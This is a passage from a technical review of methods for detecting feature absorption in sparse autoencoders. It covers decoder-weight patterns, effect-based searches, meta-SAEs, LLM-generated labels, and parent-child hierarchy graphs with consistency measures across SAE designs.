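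The weights also don't show which latent is the parent. If the decoders are scaled to length 1 and the encoders rescaled to compensate, swapping the two latents doesn't change any length or angle in the table. One would have to guess from how often each latent fires. In the toy model, the parent's latent fires on 20% of inputs and the child's on 5%.

The proof gives both features the same strength, but in real SAEs the child's own direction is probably stronger than the parent's, which would make the pattern much fainter. If it is $c$ times as strong, full absorption produces similarities of only $\pm 1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. The latent that absorbed the S in "short" has a similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, which corresponds to a $c$ of about 8.

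The S latent's similarity with the probe direction is 0.52, so the S component alone would give the two decoders a similarity of about $0.12 \times 0.52 \approx 0.062$. In 2,304 dimensions, roughly one random direction in 700 would be at least that similar to a given decoder, which amounts to more than 20 of the SAE's 16,384 latents. If the parent is unknown, a search has to consider all 134 million pairs, and well over 100,000 would reach that similarity by chance. Requiring opposed encoders would remove some of these pairs, but not those whose encoders have learned to cancel a chance overlap.

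Examining one latent at a time is no easier. When absorption is full and the parent and child are equally strong, each latent's encoder has a similarity of 0.71 with its own decoder, compared with 1 without absorption. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average of about 0.8 for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower averages for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 0.94 for the latents they examined at layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Since ordinary latents vary this much, no single cutoff would work across models. Absorption can also have little effect on this similarity, lowering it only from 1 to 0.99 if the child is eight times as strong as the parent.

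The weight pattern could be tested directly on first letters, where labelled tests have already identified many absorbing latents. Researchers could rank every possible partner of the S latent by this pattern and check whether the known absorbing latents come near the top.

### Similar effects without firing together

Another approach is to compare latents by their effects on the rest of the model. The S latent and the "short" latent both write the S direction, so later computations that depend on S should respond to both. Under full absorption, the two latents never fire on the same token. One could therefore search for pairs of latents that have similar effects but never fire together, without knowing what they mean.

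Researchers can use a second SAE to measure the effects of removing each latent in the first. They remove the latent on tokens where it fires and record how much each latent in the second SAE changes on average. This gives a list of numbers for each removed latent, and the cosine similarity between two lists shows how similar the effects are.

Suppose the second SAE has a latent for S and a latent for "short", and all activations are 1. The table gives the changes in those two latents, in that order.

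| Latent removed from the first SAE | Second SAE without absorption | Second SAE with the same absorption |
|---|---|---|
| S latent, on "sand" | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| "Short" latent, on "short" | −1, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Similarity of effects | 0.71 | 0 |

In the last column, the second SAE's S latent was already off on "short", so removing the S direction can't turn it off, and the method finds no connection. The method works only if the second SAE lacks this fault. SAEs trained from different random starts differ, but they learn from the same hierarchy under the same pressure for sparsity, so they may well absorb many of the same words.

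*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a causal similarity that compares two latents' effects input by input. A fully absorbed pair would score zero on that measure, because on every input at least one of the two latents is off and so has no effect. The search therefore has to average each latent's effects over its own tokens before comparing them.

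Researchers tried the search on Gemma-2-2B using two Gemma Scope SAEs, the second from a later layer than the first. They measured which latents fire together on about a million prompts. The strongest links between individual latents in the two SAEs mostly connected latents with related meanings. But the scores for pairs didn't pick out absorption. If the method worked, absorbed pairs should have formed a separate group with high scores. No such group appeared, and pairs that looked like absorption on a few test prompts had both high and low scores.

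Some of the high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated, and their effects may have been similar by coincidence. Others did fire together once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt. For example, a latent for words starting with E and a latent for elephants could seem never to fire together in a sample that doesn't mention elephants. More data would probably help with coincidences, but even a million prompts can miss rare combinations. A language model could instead write prompts designed to activate both latents.

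More data wouldn't help with pairs of single-word latents. A latent for "Barack" and a latent for "Obama" would never fire on the same token, but both would lead the model to predict similar text, and neither is the other's parent. Using a later layer for the second SAE makes this worse, because the model has had more layers in which to map different inputs to the same representation. Training the second SAE on the same layer as the first, with a different seed, might therefore work better.

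Ordinary splitting also matches the description. The latents for lowercase l and capital L fire on different tokens, and both supply the L direction. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a simpler case, in which two latents have the same decoder direction. One fires only when a feature's strength is 2 or less, and the other only when it is above 2. They never fire together and the reconstruction is perfect, but there is no parent or child.

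Cosine similarity may also be the wrong way to compare the effects. If "short" is eight times as strong as S, removing its latent changes the second SAE's two latents by −1 and −8, and the similarity with the S latent's effects drops from 0.71 to 0.12. Under absorption, the child's effects should include the parent's but not the reverse. A score for how much of one latent's effect another reproduces would fit this better, and might also exclude split latents that each have effects of their own. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against this score than against the idea, although even a better score would miss partial absorption if it required that the latents never fire together.

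### Taking a latent apart

A latent that has absorbed "starts with S" should have an S component in its decoder direction, and breaking that direction into parts may reveal it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a meta-SAE to do this, which is an SAE that learns to reconstruct another SAE's decoder directions instead of a language model's activations. The meta-SAE breaks each decoder direction into a combination of its own latents, called meta-latents.

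The meta-SAE was trained on the directions of the 49,152 latents in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Because this is a small dataset, training made 2,000 passes over it. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents and uses an average of four to describe each latent. The table shows some of the results.

| Latent | Parts found by the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Electricity, German, space, science, fame, an initial capital E |
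| Rugby | Playing sports, sports leagues, Ireland, actions in general, an initial R |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

A language model wrote descriptions of the latents and the meta-latents. To check them, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by guessing. The meta-latents are therefore informative overall, although any single one could be wrong.

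The "Einstein" latent apparently includes a "starts with a capital E" component, as an absorbing latent would. But absorption also requires the general latent for E to be off or weak on "Einstein", and a meta-SAE can't show this because it uses only decoder directions. Leask and colleagues don't measure absorption. To test for it, one could find the latent in the original SAE most similar to the capital E meta-latent and check how strongly it fires on "Einstein". Repeating this for every meta-latent would produce a list of possible parents and children without needing a hierarchy in advance.

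The extra step is necessary because latents can merge features for reasons other than absorption. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and would need only one to represent a blue square. A meta-SAE could find a "blue" part in the "blue square" latent, but the larger SAE has no general "blue" latent that could fail to fire.

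A meta-SAE can also miss absorption. This one explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. In the "short" latent, the S component makes up about 1.4% of the squared length, so a meta-SAE could leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The meta-SAE is also trained to be sparse, and if two parts usually occur in the same latents, it can merge them into one meta-latent. It sometimes finds spelling components, such as the letter parts in "Einstein" and "Rugby", but failing to find one is only weak evidence that there is no absorption. Chanin and colleagues hope that extensions of meta-SAEs could help solve absorption as well as describe it.

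### Comparing separately trained autoencoders

Narrow SAEs tend to have less absorption, so researchers could match a narrow SAE's S latent with its counterpart in a wider SAE and look for inputs on which only the narrow SAE's fires. Bussmann and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their "Lily" example, where the latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" in the wider SAE.

Decoder directions are a sensible way to match the latents, because absorption affects when the parent's latent fires but not the direction it writes. Leask and colleagues use them to compare SAEs of different widths, in a method called stitching that moves latents from one SAE to another. They class a latent in the wider SAE as new if its similarity with every latent in the narrower one is below a cutoff, which is 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Adding new latents to the narrower SAE tends to improve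 its reconstruction, while adding the others tends to make it worse unless they replace the latents they resemble.

Stitching alone wouldn't reveal absorption. A "short" latent would probably count as new, even if it had also taken over part of the old S latent's role. A matched pair of S latents that write nearly the same direction but fire differently would be better evidence. Such pairs should stand out because, between GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, decoder similarity predicts similarity of firing well once it exceeds 0.5 ($R^2 = 0.87$).

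However, the narrow SAE is not a reliable reference. Feature hedging affects its latents more, so its S latent may fire on a word because it has picked up part of a correlated feature. A gap between the two latents could then reflect an improvement in the wider SAE rather than absorption.

Suvorikova and colleagues describe how absorption would appear when comparing an SAE that has it with one that doesn't. They measure how similarly two latents fire on a scale from 0, for latents that never fire together, to 1, for latents whose activations are always proportional. The table shows the values their formulas give for the frequencies in the four-feature toy model, where a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent also contain the child. For comparison, it includes a harmless split in which a second latent takes over the same fifth. Every row gives a similarity to the general latent in the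 SAE without absorption.

| | Absorption | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Firing of the latent that keeps four fifths of the inputs | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Firing of the latent that takes over one fifth | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Decoder of the latent that takes over one fifth | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Researchers who look only at the general latent can't use its firing pattern to distinguish absorption from splitting, because the pattern is identical in both cases. The decoders differ, but partly because the model of splitting gives all the latents the same decoder direction, and real split latents needn't share one. A better clue is that the SAE without absorption also has a specific latent, which fires on exactly the same inputs as the absorbing latent.

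To compare whole SAEs, Suvorikova and colleagues treat each latent's average squared activation as an amount to distribute among the other SAE's latents, favoring those that fire similarly. In their model of absorption, the share of the general latent's amount that goes to the absorbing latent approaches the share that has been absorbed, 20% in this example. This share would measure absorption without labels. But the result covers only two latents in each SAE, and in a full dictionary the same amounts could be divided among thousands.

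Their main experiments compare SAEs trained with different seeds and don't look for absorption, but they show how hard it would be to find. In five small SAEs for a model trained on children's stories, the average cost between two SAEs was 1.03 on texts about animals and 1.05 on texts about families, where 0 means proportional firing and 2 means never firing together. Absorbing a fifth of a parent would by itself raise the cost of matching the parent's latent from 0 to only 0.21. The method's smoothing accounts for part of the average cost, but ordinary differences between seeds could still easily hide absorption.

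Two latents in these SAEs that both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my" show the ambiguity. On family texts, almost 99% of the first latent's amount went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's total. The second latent seems broader, but the first could be narrower because of absorption or splitting, or because it represents a slightly different concept.

### Turning a description into labels

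The remaining option is to guess the parent concept and create the missing labels. Researchers routinely ask a language model to describe a latent from examples that activate it. They could treat the description as a hypothesis about what the latent should detect, and test it as follows:

1. Have a language model describe the latent from its strongest examples.
2. Have a language model label new inputs as matching the description or not, without seeing whether the latent fires on them.
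3. Train a probe on these labels and check it on held-out inputs.
4. Find inputs that match the description, and that the probe classifies correctly, but on which the latent is off or weak.
5. Run the ablation test or Karvonen and colleagues' projection test on those inputs.

For example, a language model would probably describe latent 6510 as detecting words that start with S. It would then label "short" as a match, which would show that the latent fails to fire on a word that fits its description.

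No published work appears to have turned this into an absorption test. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) come closest in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, which measures how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They give a language model 15 examples for a latent, ask it to write ten similar texts, and count how many activate the latent. They leave out the latent's description because, if the latent failed to fire on a text written from it, either the latent or the description could be at fault.

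They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with highly accurate descriptions, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts and 23 on no more than a fifth. The texts seem to have been fair tests. When people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's real examples, they judged 79% of the texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of unseen real examples.

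Tian and colleagues call absorption a special case of this low sensitivity, and some of the trends match those for absorption. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and it rose with L0. But the method doesn't check whether another latent fires in place of the one that failed to, so it also counts misses that aren't absorption. ReLU SAEs had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma-2-2B, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found that sparse ReLU SAEs often miss a letter without any other latent absorbing it.

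Ten texts can also easily miss a gap. If other latents have absorbed 9% of a concept, there is about a 39% chance that ten random examples of the concept will include no absorbed cases. The real chance is probably higher, because the language model imitates examples that leave out the fully absorbed cases.

Using a language model to label a large sample from a description would cover more cases, but it introduces errors. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 inputs contain a concept, and the model labels all of them correctly but also labels 1% of the others as containing it. That adds 990 false matches, so a latent that fires on exactly the 1,000 correct inputs would appear to miss almost half of its concept.

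The probe can filter out many of these errors if they are random, since random errors don't share a direction. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the probe can learn them. Suppose a latent detects deception, but the language model also labels sarcasm as deceptive. The probe will learn a direction that includes sarcasm. On sarcastic passages, the deception latent will correctly stay off, and a sarcasm latent will supply part of the probe direction. The projection test would then give a false positive for absorption.

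A description that is too broad causes the same problem. In early experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, which they attribute to some descriptions being too general. Repeating the test with several independently written descriptions and keeping only the gaps that appear with all of them would reduce this risk.

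Cao and colleagues use a latent's own firing as the labels when they look for parents and children inside an SAE. They train a probe to predict when the child's latent fires, treat the probe's direction as the child's true concept, and check that both latents' decoders point towards it. They apply this check only to pairs that fire together, which excludes full absorption.

Training a probe on the parent latent's own firing wouldn't reveal its gaps either, so the probe's labels have to come from outside the SAE. If the S latent is off on "short", labels based on its firing mark "short" as a negative example. A linear probe can learn that exception, because the latent's encoder is itself a linear classifier that has already learned it.

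First letters would again be a good place to start. A language model could describe latent 6510 and use that description to label the vocabulary. Researchers could then compare the absorption rate from these labels with the rate from exact labels, which would show how much error the descriptions and labels add before anyone relies on them to study deception.

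## Recovering a hierarchy from the autoencoder and testing its consistency

Researchers can also start from pairs of latents that fire together, whereas the search for latents with shared effects used pairs that never do. If a latent for tennis rackets fires almost only on images where a latent for tennis also fires, "tennis" is probably the parent and "racket" the child. Repeating this comparison for every pair gives a graph of parents and children without using any labels. Researchers can then measure how reliably each parent fires when its children do. Most of this work uses SAEs for images.

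### Building a graph from firing patterns

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, built such a graph for a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 latents. It reads CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space. For every pair of latents, they estimate how likely $p$ is to fire when $c$ fires, and give more weight to inputs on which $c$ fires strongly:

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\;a_p(x)>0,\;a_c(x)>0} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\;a_c(x)>0} a_c(x)}$$

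Here $a_p(x)$ and $a_c(x)$ are the two latents' activations on input $x$. If $C_{pc}$ reaches a chosen threshold, $p$ becomes a parent of $c$. Suppose two latents have these activations on seven images (the numbers are invented):

| Image | Tennis latent | Racket latent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |
| E | 6 | 0 |
| F | 7 | 0 |
| G | 5 | 0 |

The racket latent's activations add up to 16, and 15 of that comes from images on which the tennis latent also fires, so $C$ is $15/16 \approx 0.94$. The tennis latent's activations add up to 28, and 10 of that comes from images on which the racket latent also fires, so $C$ in this direction is $10/28 \approx 0.36$. With a threshold of 0.9, the graph has a link from tennis to racket and none from racket to tennis.

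The tennis latent fires on three of the four racket images, so a simple count would give 0.75. The weighted value $C$ is higher because the one image it misses is D, where the racket latent is weak. If the tennis latent had missed image A instead, $C$ would have been 0.63 and the graph would have had no link.

Wittenmayer and colleagues apply the formula to small patches of each image. On whole images, "field" could become a parent of "cow" because cows and fields often appear in the same picture. Their links cover parts as well as kinds, so a turtle's shell and a leatherback turtle could both be children of "turtle".

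To test the graph, paid annotators rated 990 linked pairs, along with 110 random pairs as a control. They rated most of the linked pairs as mostly or fully related. The direction of the links was less certain. When a language model judged which concept in a pair was more general, its answer matched the graph about 80% of the time, even though this test used only pairs that were consistent and related.

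### Four measures of consistency

Parents in a plausible graph can still fire unreliably, so Grandien and colleagues define four measures of how parents and children fire together. The values below are for the seven images above, where the parent has a single child.

- Activation implication is the share of the child's inputs on which the parent also fires, $P(a_p>0 \mid a_c>0)$. In the example it is 3/4.
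- Activation dominance is the share of inputs on which the parent is at least as strong as the child, counting only inputs where both fire: $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p>0,\ a_c>0)$. Only image C qualifies, which gives 1/3.
- Refinement frequency is the share of the parent's inputs on which at least one of its children fires, $P(\max_c a_c>0 \mid a_p>0)$. Here it is 3/6.
- Conditional correlation is the Spearman (rank) correlation between $a_p$ and $\max_c a_c$, over inputs on which at least one child fires. Here it is 0.2.

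Full absorption lowers activation implication because the parent does not activate when the child does. Grandien and colleagues intend conditional correlation to detect a milder problem, in which the parent still activates, but less strongly as the child's activation increases.

The example contains this fault, but the correlation doesn't show it. On images A to C, the tennis latent gets steadily weaker as the racket latent gets stronger, so their correlation is −1. The calculation also includes image D, because a child fires on it. There the racket latent fires weakly and the tennis latent doesn't fire, which raises the correlation to 0.2. A parent that doesn't fire on its child's weakest examples can therefore score better on this measure than one that fires whenever its child does.

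Refinement frequency should be read more cautiously than the other three, because a low value may mean only that the SAE has no latent for many kinds of tennis image, or that many such images are generic.

Two further measures concern meaning. Hierarchical abstractness, as Grandien and colleagues call it, is how often the child in a pair is more specific than the parent, meaning that the images that activate it resemble each other more closely. Random pairs would score about 0.5. Sibling similarity measures how closely the images for one parent's children resemble each other.

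### Six designs compared on images

Grandien and colleagues applied these measures to six SAE designs with about 6,144 latents each, of which 64 fire on an input. They trained each design with three random seeds on three image encoders: CLIP; DINOv2, which learns from images without text; and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. For CLIP and DINOv2, they built the graph from 500,000 images and evaluated it on another 500,000. Gemma-4 produces 280 activations per image, one for each patch, so they used 50,000 images for the graph and 70,000 for the evaluation.

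They used Wittenmayer and colleagues' formula with a threshold of 0.9, leaving out latents that fired on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images. They then removed small isolated groups and any latent with more than 5% of the dictionary as children, since such latents tend to fire on nearly everything. Finally, they deleted links that a longer path already implied, such as a direct link from "animal" to "chicken" when "animal" leads to "bird" and "bird" to "chicken".

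The table gives the average results for CLIP. A latent below the second level has a parent that itself has a parent.

| Design | Latents in the graph | Parents | Latents below the second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE (penalises groups of latents by different amounts) | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka with nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka with nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
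| H-SAE (built-in hierarchy) | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies therefore have only two levels. The exception is the second Matryoshka design. It reconstructs each image several times, using its 64 strongest latents, then its 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. Some of its families are convincing, such as one that places chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. Another puts swimming pools and billiard tables under one parent, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for both.

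Even the ordinary TopK SAE contains sensible families. Its parents are usually more abstract than their children, and siblings resemble each other. But its parents often fire more weakly than their children, parent and child activation strengths are poorly correlated, and a parent seldom has an active child. EWG-SAE does no better on these three measures.

The two Matryoshka designs do better overall on the measures of firing, and the one with nested sparsity levels is usually ahead. The nested dictionaries, which did well on spelling, produce mostly abstract latents, and parents are not more abstract than their children beyond what chance would predict. A low absorption score on first letters therefore doesn't guarantee a good hierarchy on images.

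*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds a hierarchy into its model, H-SAE, based on the idea that an activation that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". Each parent latent has its own small SAE, whose latents are the parent's children. This SAE runs only when the parent fires, so each parent-child pair fires consistently by design. In Grandien and colleagues' version, 361 parents have 16 children each.

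However, the children respond to less coherent sets of images than their parents do, so the abstractness score is close to zero, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. One parent fires on kitchens and living rooms, but its children have no clear connection to either. Activation implication can therefore be perfect without any hierarchy of concepts. This result comes from image encodings, and H-SAE might do better on language.

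Matching-pursuit SAEs have the opposite problem, because once one latent has accounted for a direction, similar latents have little left to explain and seldom fire on the same input. No links survived on CLIP. On Gemma-4, two of the three seeds produced a graph, and each graph had a single parent.

Grandien and colleagues checked part of their method against ImageNet, an image collection whose 1,000 classes have a known hierarchy. They treated membership of a class as a latent that is either on or off. The child class scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs, so the abstractness measure works well when the hierarchy is real. The check doesn't cover the four measures of firing, and it could have revealed little about them. If every image of a terrier counts as an image of a dog, activation implication is 1 by definition, and on-or-off values can't show whether a parent fires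 too weakly.

### Soft absorption and partial absorption

Grandien and colleagues conclude that absorption has a "soft" form, in which a stronger child suppresses a parent that is still active. They found it in every design they could measure, including the Matryoshka SAEs and H-SAE. The average conditional correlation was above zero for every SAE, but every SAE also had many parents with a negative correlation.

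Soft absorption is similar to partial absorption, but the two are identified from different evidence and either can occur without the other. Partial absorption requires another latent to supply the missing part of the parent's direction, whereas soft absorption is a pattern in how strongly two latents fire.

In Peng and colleagues' notation, with feature strengths $z_p$ and $z_c$ and an absorbed amount $\delta$, perfect reconstruction requires the two latents to fire at

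$$a_c = z_c \qquad\qquad a_p = z_p - \delta z_c$$

If the two features vary equally and have a correlation of $r$, the latents' correlation is negative only when $\delta$ is greater than $r$. With $r = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the latents still have a correlation of about 0.35, even though the child has taken over a good part of the parent's direction. A positive average conditional correlation is therefore weak evidence that an SAE is free of partial absorption.

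The toy model with a parent of varying strength is a more extreme case. Whenever both latents fired, the child's latent stayed at about 1.27 while the parent's varied between 0.12 and 0.22. Because the child's activation was nearly constant, the two could hardly have been negatively correlated, even though the child's latent supplied most of the parent's direction.

Activation dominance would detect that case, since 0.22 is far below 1.27. But it can also be low without absorption. Grandien and colleagues point out that a model may be more confident that an image shows an egg than that the egg is a chicken's. A negative correlation can also arise without absorption, because a close-up of a racket may show little else that suggests tennis.

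A direct check would be to measure whether the child's decoder contains some of the parent's decoder direction. Cao and colleagues report the average size of the similarity between the two decoders in GPT-2 small, for pairs in which the parent always fires with the child. It is 0.060 in a TopK SAE and 0.044 in a Tree SAE, while two random directions in that model's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. These small overlaps don't rule out absorption, because in the "short" case study the S component alone would give the two latents' decoders a similarity of only about 0.06.

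### The pairs that a graph leaves out

A more basic problem is that these graphs miss fully absorbed pairs, because they link latents that fire together and a fully absorbed pair never does. If the S latent never fires when the "short" latent does, $C$ is zero and the graph has no link between them. Activation implication then measures how reliably parents fire, but only in pairs that were selected because their parents fire reliably.

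Suppose a parent should have 20 children and the SAE has fully absorbed it into five of them. The graph would show only the other 15, with an average implication of about 1, although the average over all 20 would be 0.75. If the parent had instead fired nine times out of ten on those five children, the pairs would have stayed in the graph and lowered its average. The SAE would therefore score higher for losing the five pairs completely than for mostly preserving them.

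Grandien and colleagues recognise that their threshold controls for full absorption, and they treat extracting a graph as an open problem. Their comparison is still informative about the pairs that remain, and the size of the graph gives some evidence about the pairs that don't. But a graph may also be small because few of the SAE's latents have parents, and without labels nobody can tell how many links are missing.

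*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes a stricter way to organise latents, called a concept lattice, which groups inputs by the latents that fire on all of them. The lattice describes exactly how the SAE fires, but it allows no exceptions, so a single absorbed word removes the S latent from the list of latents shared by all S-words. This makes the lattice even more sensitive to absorption than a threshold.

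A lower threshold helps with pairs that are only sometimes absorbed. At 0.5, a parent keeps its link to a child even if it misses up to half of the child's weighted activations. When Grandien and colleagues varied the threshold, the size of the graph, the implication and the correlation changed, but the differences between designs stayed much the same. But no positive threshold can restore a pair that never fires together, and a low threshold admits false parents. For example, a latent that fires on half of all inputs has a $C$ of about 0.5 with every unrelated latent.

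Another option is masked cosine similarity, which earlier work on SAEs introduced. It is the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations, taken only over the inputs on which the child fires:

$$\text{MCS}(p,c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\;a_c(x)>0} a_p(x)\,a_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x:\;a_c(x)>0} a_p(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x:\;a_c(x)>0} a_c(x)^2}}$$

For tennis and racket, this is 0.86. If each latent fires at a fixed strength and the parent fires on a share $q$ of the child's inputs, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{q}$. A parent that fires on half of the child's inputs scores 0.71, so the same threshold is easier to reach. But a fully absorbed pair still scores zero, because the numerator is zero.

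Cao and colleagues tried four variants of this measure on their Tree SAEs. The variant that found the most coherent pairs used only whether each latent fired, not how strongly. It equals $\sqrt{q}$ exactly, so it ranks pairs in the same order as a count of how often the parent fires with the child.

Grandien and colleagues could link 504 latents of the matching-pursuit SAE on CLIP when they built their graphs with masked cosine similarity, but the links were poor. Parents fired on only 12% of their children's inputs, and almost no parent was more abstract than its child. Activation dominance was still 0.94, because it counts only the few inputs on which both latents fire. The measures therefore have to be read together, starting with implication.

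### Nested firing without nested concepts

Graphs built from firing patterns also include false parent-child pairs. Cao and colleagues describe a latent in one of their Tree SAEs that fires on about 20% of tokens and has no evident meaning. Most of the interpretable latents they examined fire only when it does, so judged by firing alone, it is a parent of unrelated concepts.

Weak firing causes similar mistakes. Another latent responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". One of its apparent children fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fires only faintly on those words, but the formula for $C$ ignores how strongly the parent fires.

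Grandien and colleagues use one CLIP or DINOv2 vector per image, so features for things that often appear in the same image can end up linked. In one of their examples, a parent feature that fires mostly on birds against an open sky has children for plants and for pictures of the moon. Wittenmayer and colleagues avoided this problem by using patches instead of whole images.

Cao and colleagues therefore also check decoder directions, requiring both latents to point towards the child's concept. This check correctly scores the political latent as a poor match for the time latent, but it isn't sufficient alone either. A latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", matched the direction for "Monday" better than the time latent did.

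A search for pairs that pass the check on directions but fail the one on firing might find candidates for absorption without the circularity. A fully absorbed pair should show this combination, because the child's concept includes the parent's direction while the parent doesn't fire. Cao and colleagues don't run such a search, and it would also return false matches like the one between "Mon" and "Monday".

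*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) provides figures on false hierarchies. The researchers trained SAEs at seven points during the training of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, to see which latents appear early and persist. In the smaller model, 51 latents persisted through most of training. The researchers linked them to narrower latents that fire mostly on inputs where the persistent ones also fire. Removing all 51 at once damaged the model's predictions far more than removing a similar number of narrow latents.

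Stecher and colleagues then tested whether the links join general concepts to specific ones. For each link, they compared the eight tokens that most strongly activate each of the two latents. They called the link taxonomic if the latents shared at least four of these tokens. Otherwise they called it merely predictive, meaning that one latent's firing helps to predict the other's. Merely predictive links made up 99.6% of the 916 links in the core graph and 95.2% of 3,409 links outside it.

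One latent traced by hand fires on words that open a sentence, such as "Although" and "Despite". Its descendants include latents for words between slashes and for nouns such as "leader". Of seven broad latents below it, only three are real specialisations. The other four fall inside its firing pattern because of where words tend to occur in text.

The 99.6% figure is probably too high, because a genuine child can easily fail the test. If dogs make up 5% of the inputs that activate an "animal" latent, its eight strongest examples will typically include at most one dog, and are very unlikely to include four. Partial absorption makes overlap even less likely, because it weakens the parent on the inputs where the child is strong. A small overlap therefore can't show that a link is free of absorption, although Stecher and colleagues describe their predictive links as "non-absorbed".

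Their SAEs were also trained on only about 256,000 tokens at most, compared with 500 million for the SAEs in SAEBench, so some of the odd links may come from latents that never came to represent a concept. The hand-traced example doesn't depend on the cutoff of four shared tokens, and it agrees with what Cao and colleagues found in fully trained SAEs. Researchers would have to inspect what a recovered parent and its children respond to before testing the parent for absorption, because a parent that was never general has nothing for its children to absorb.
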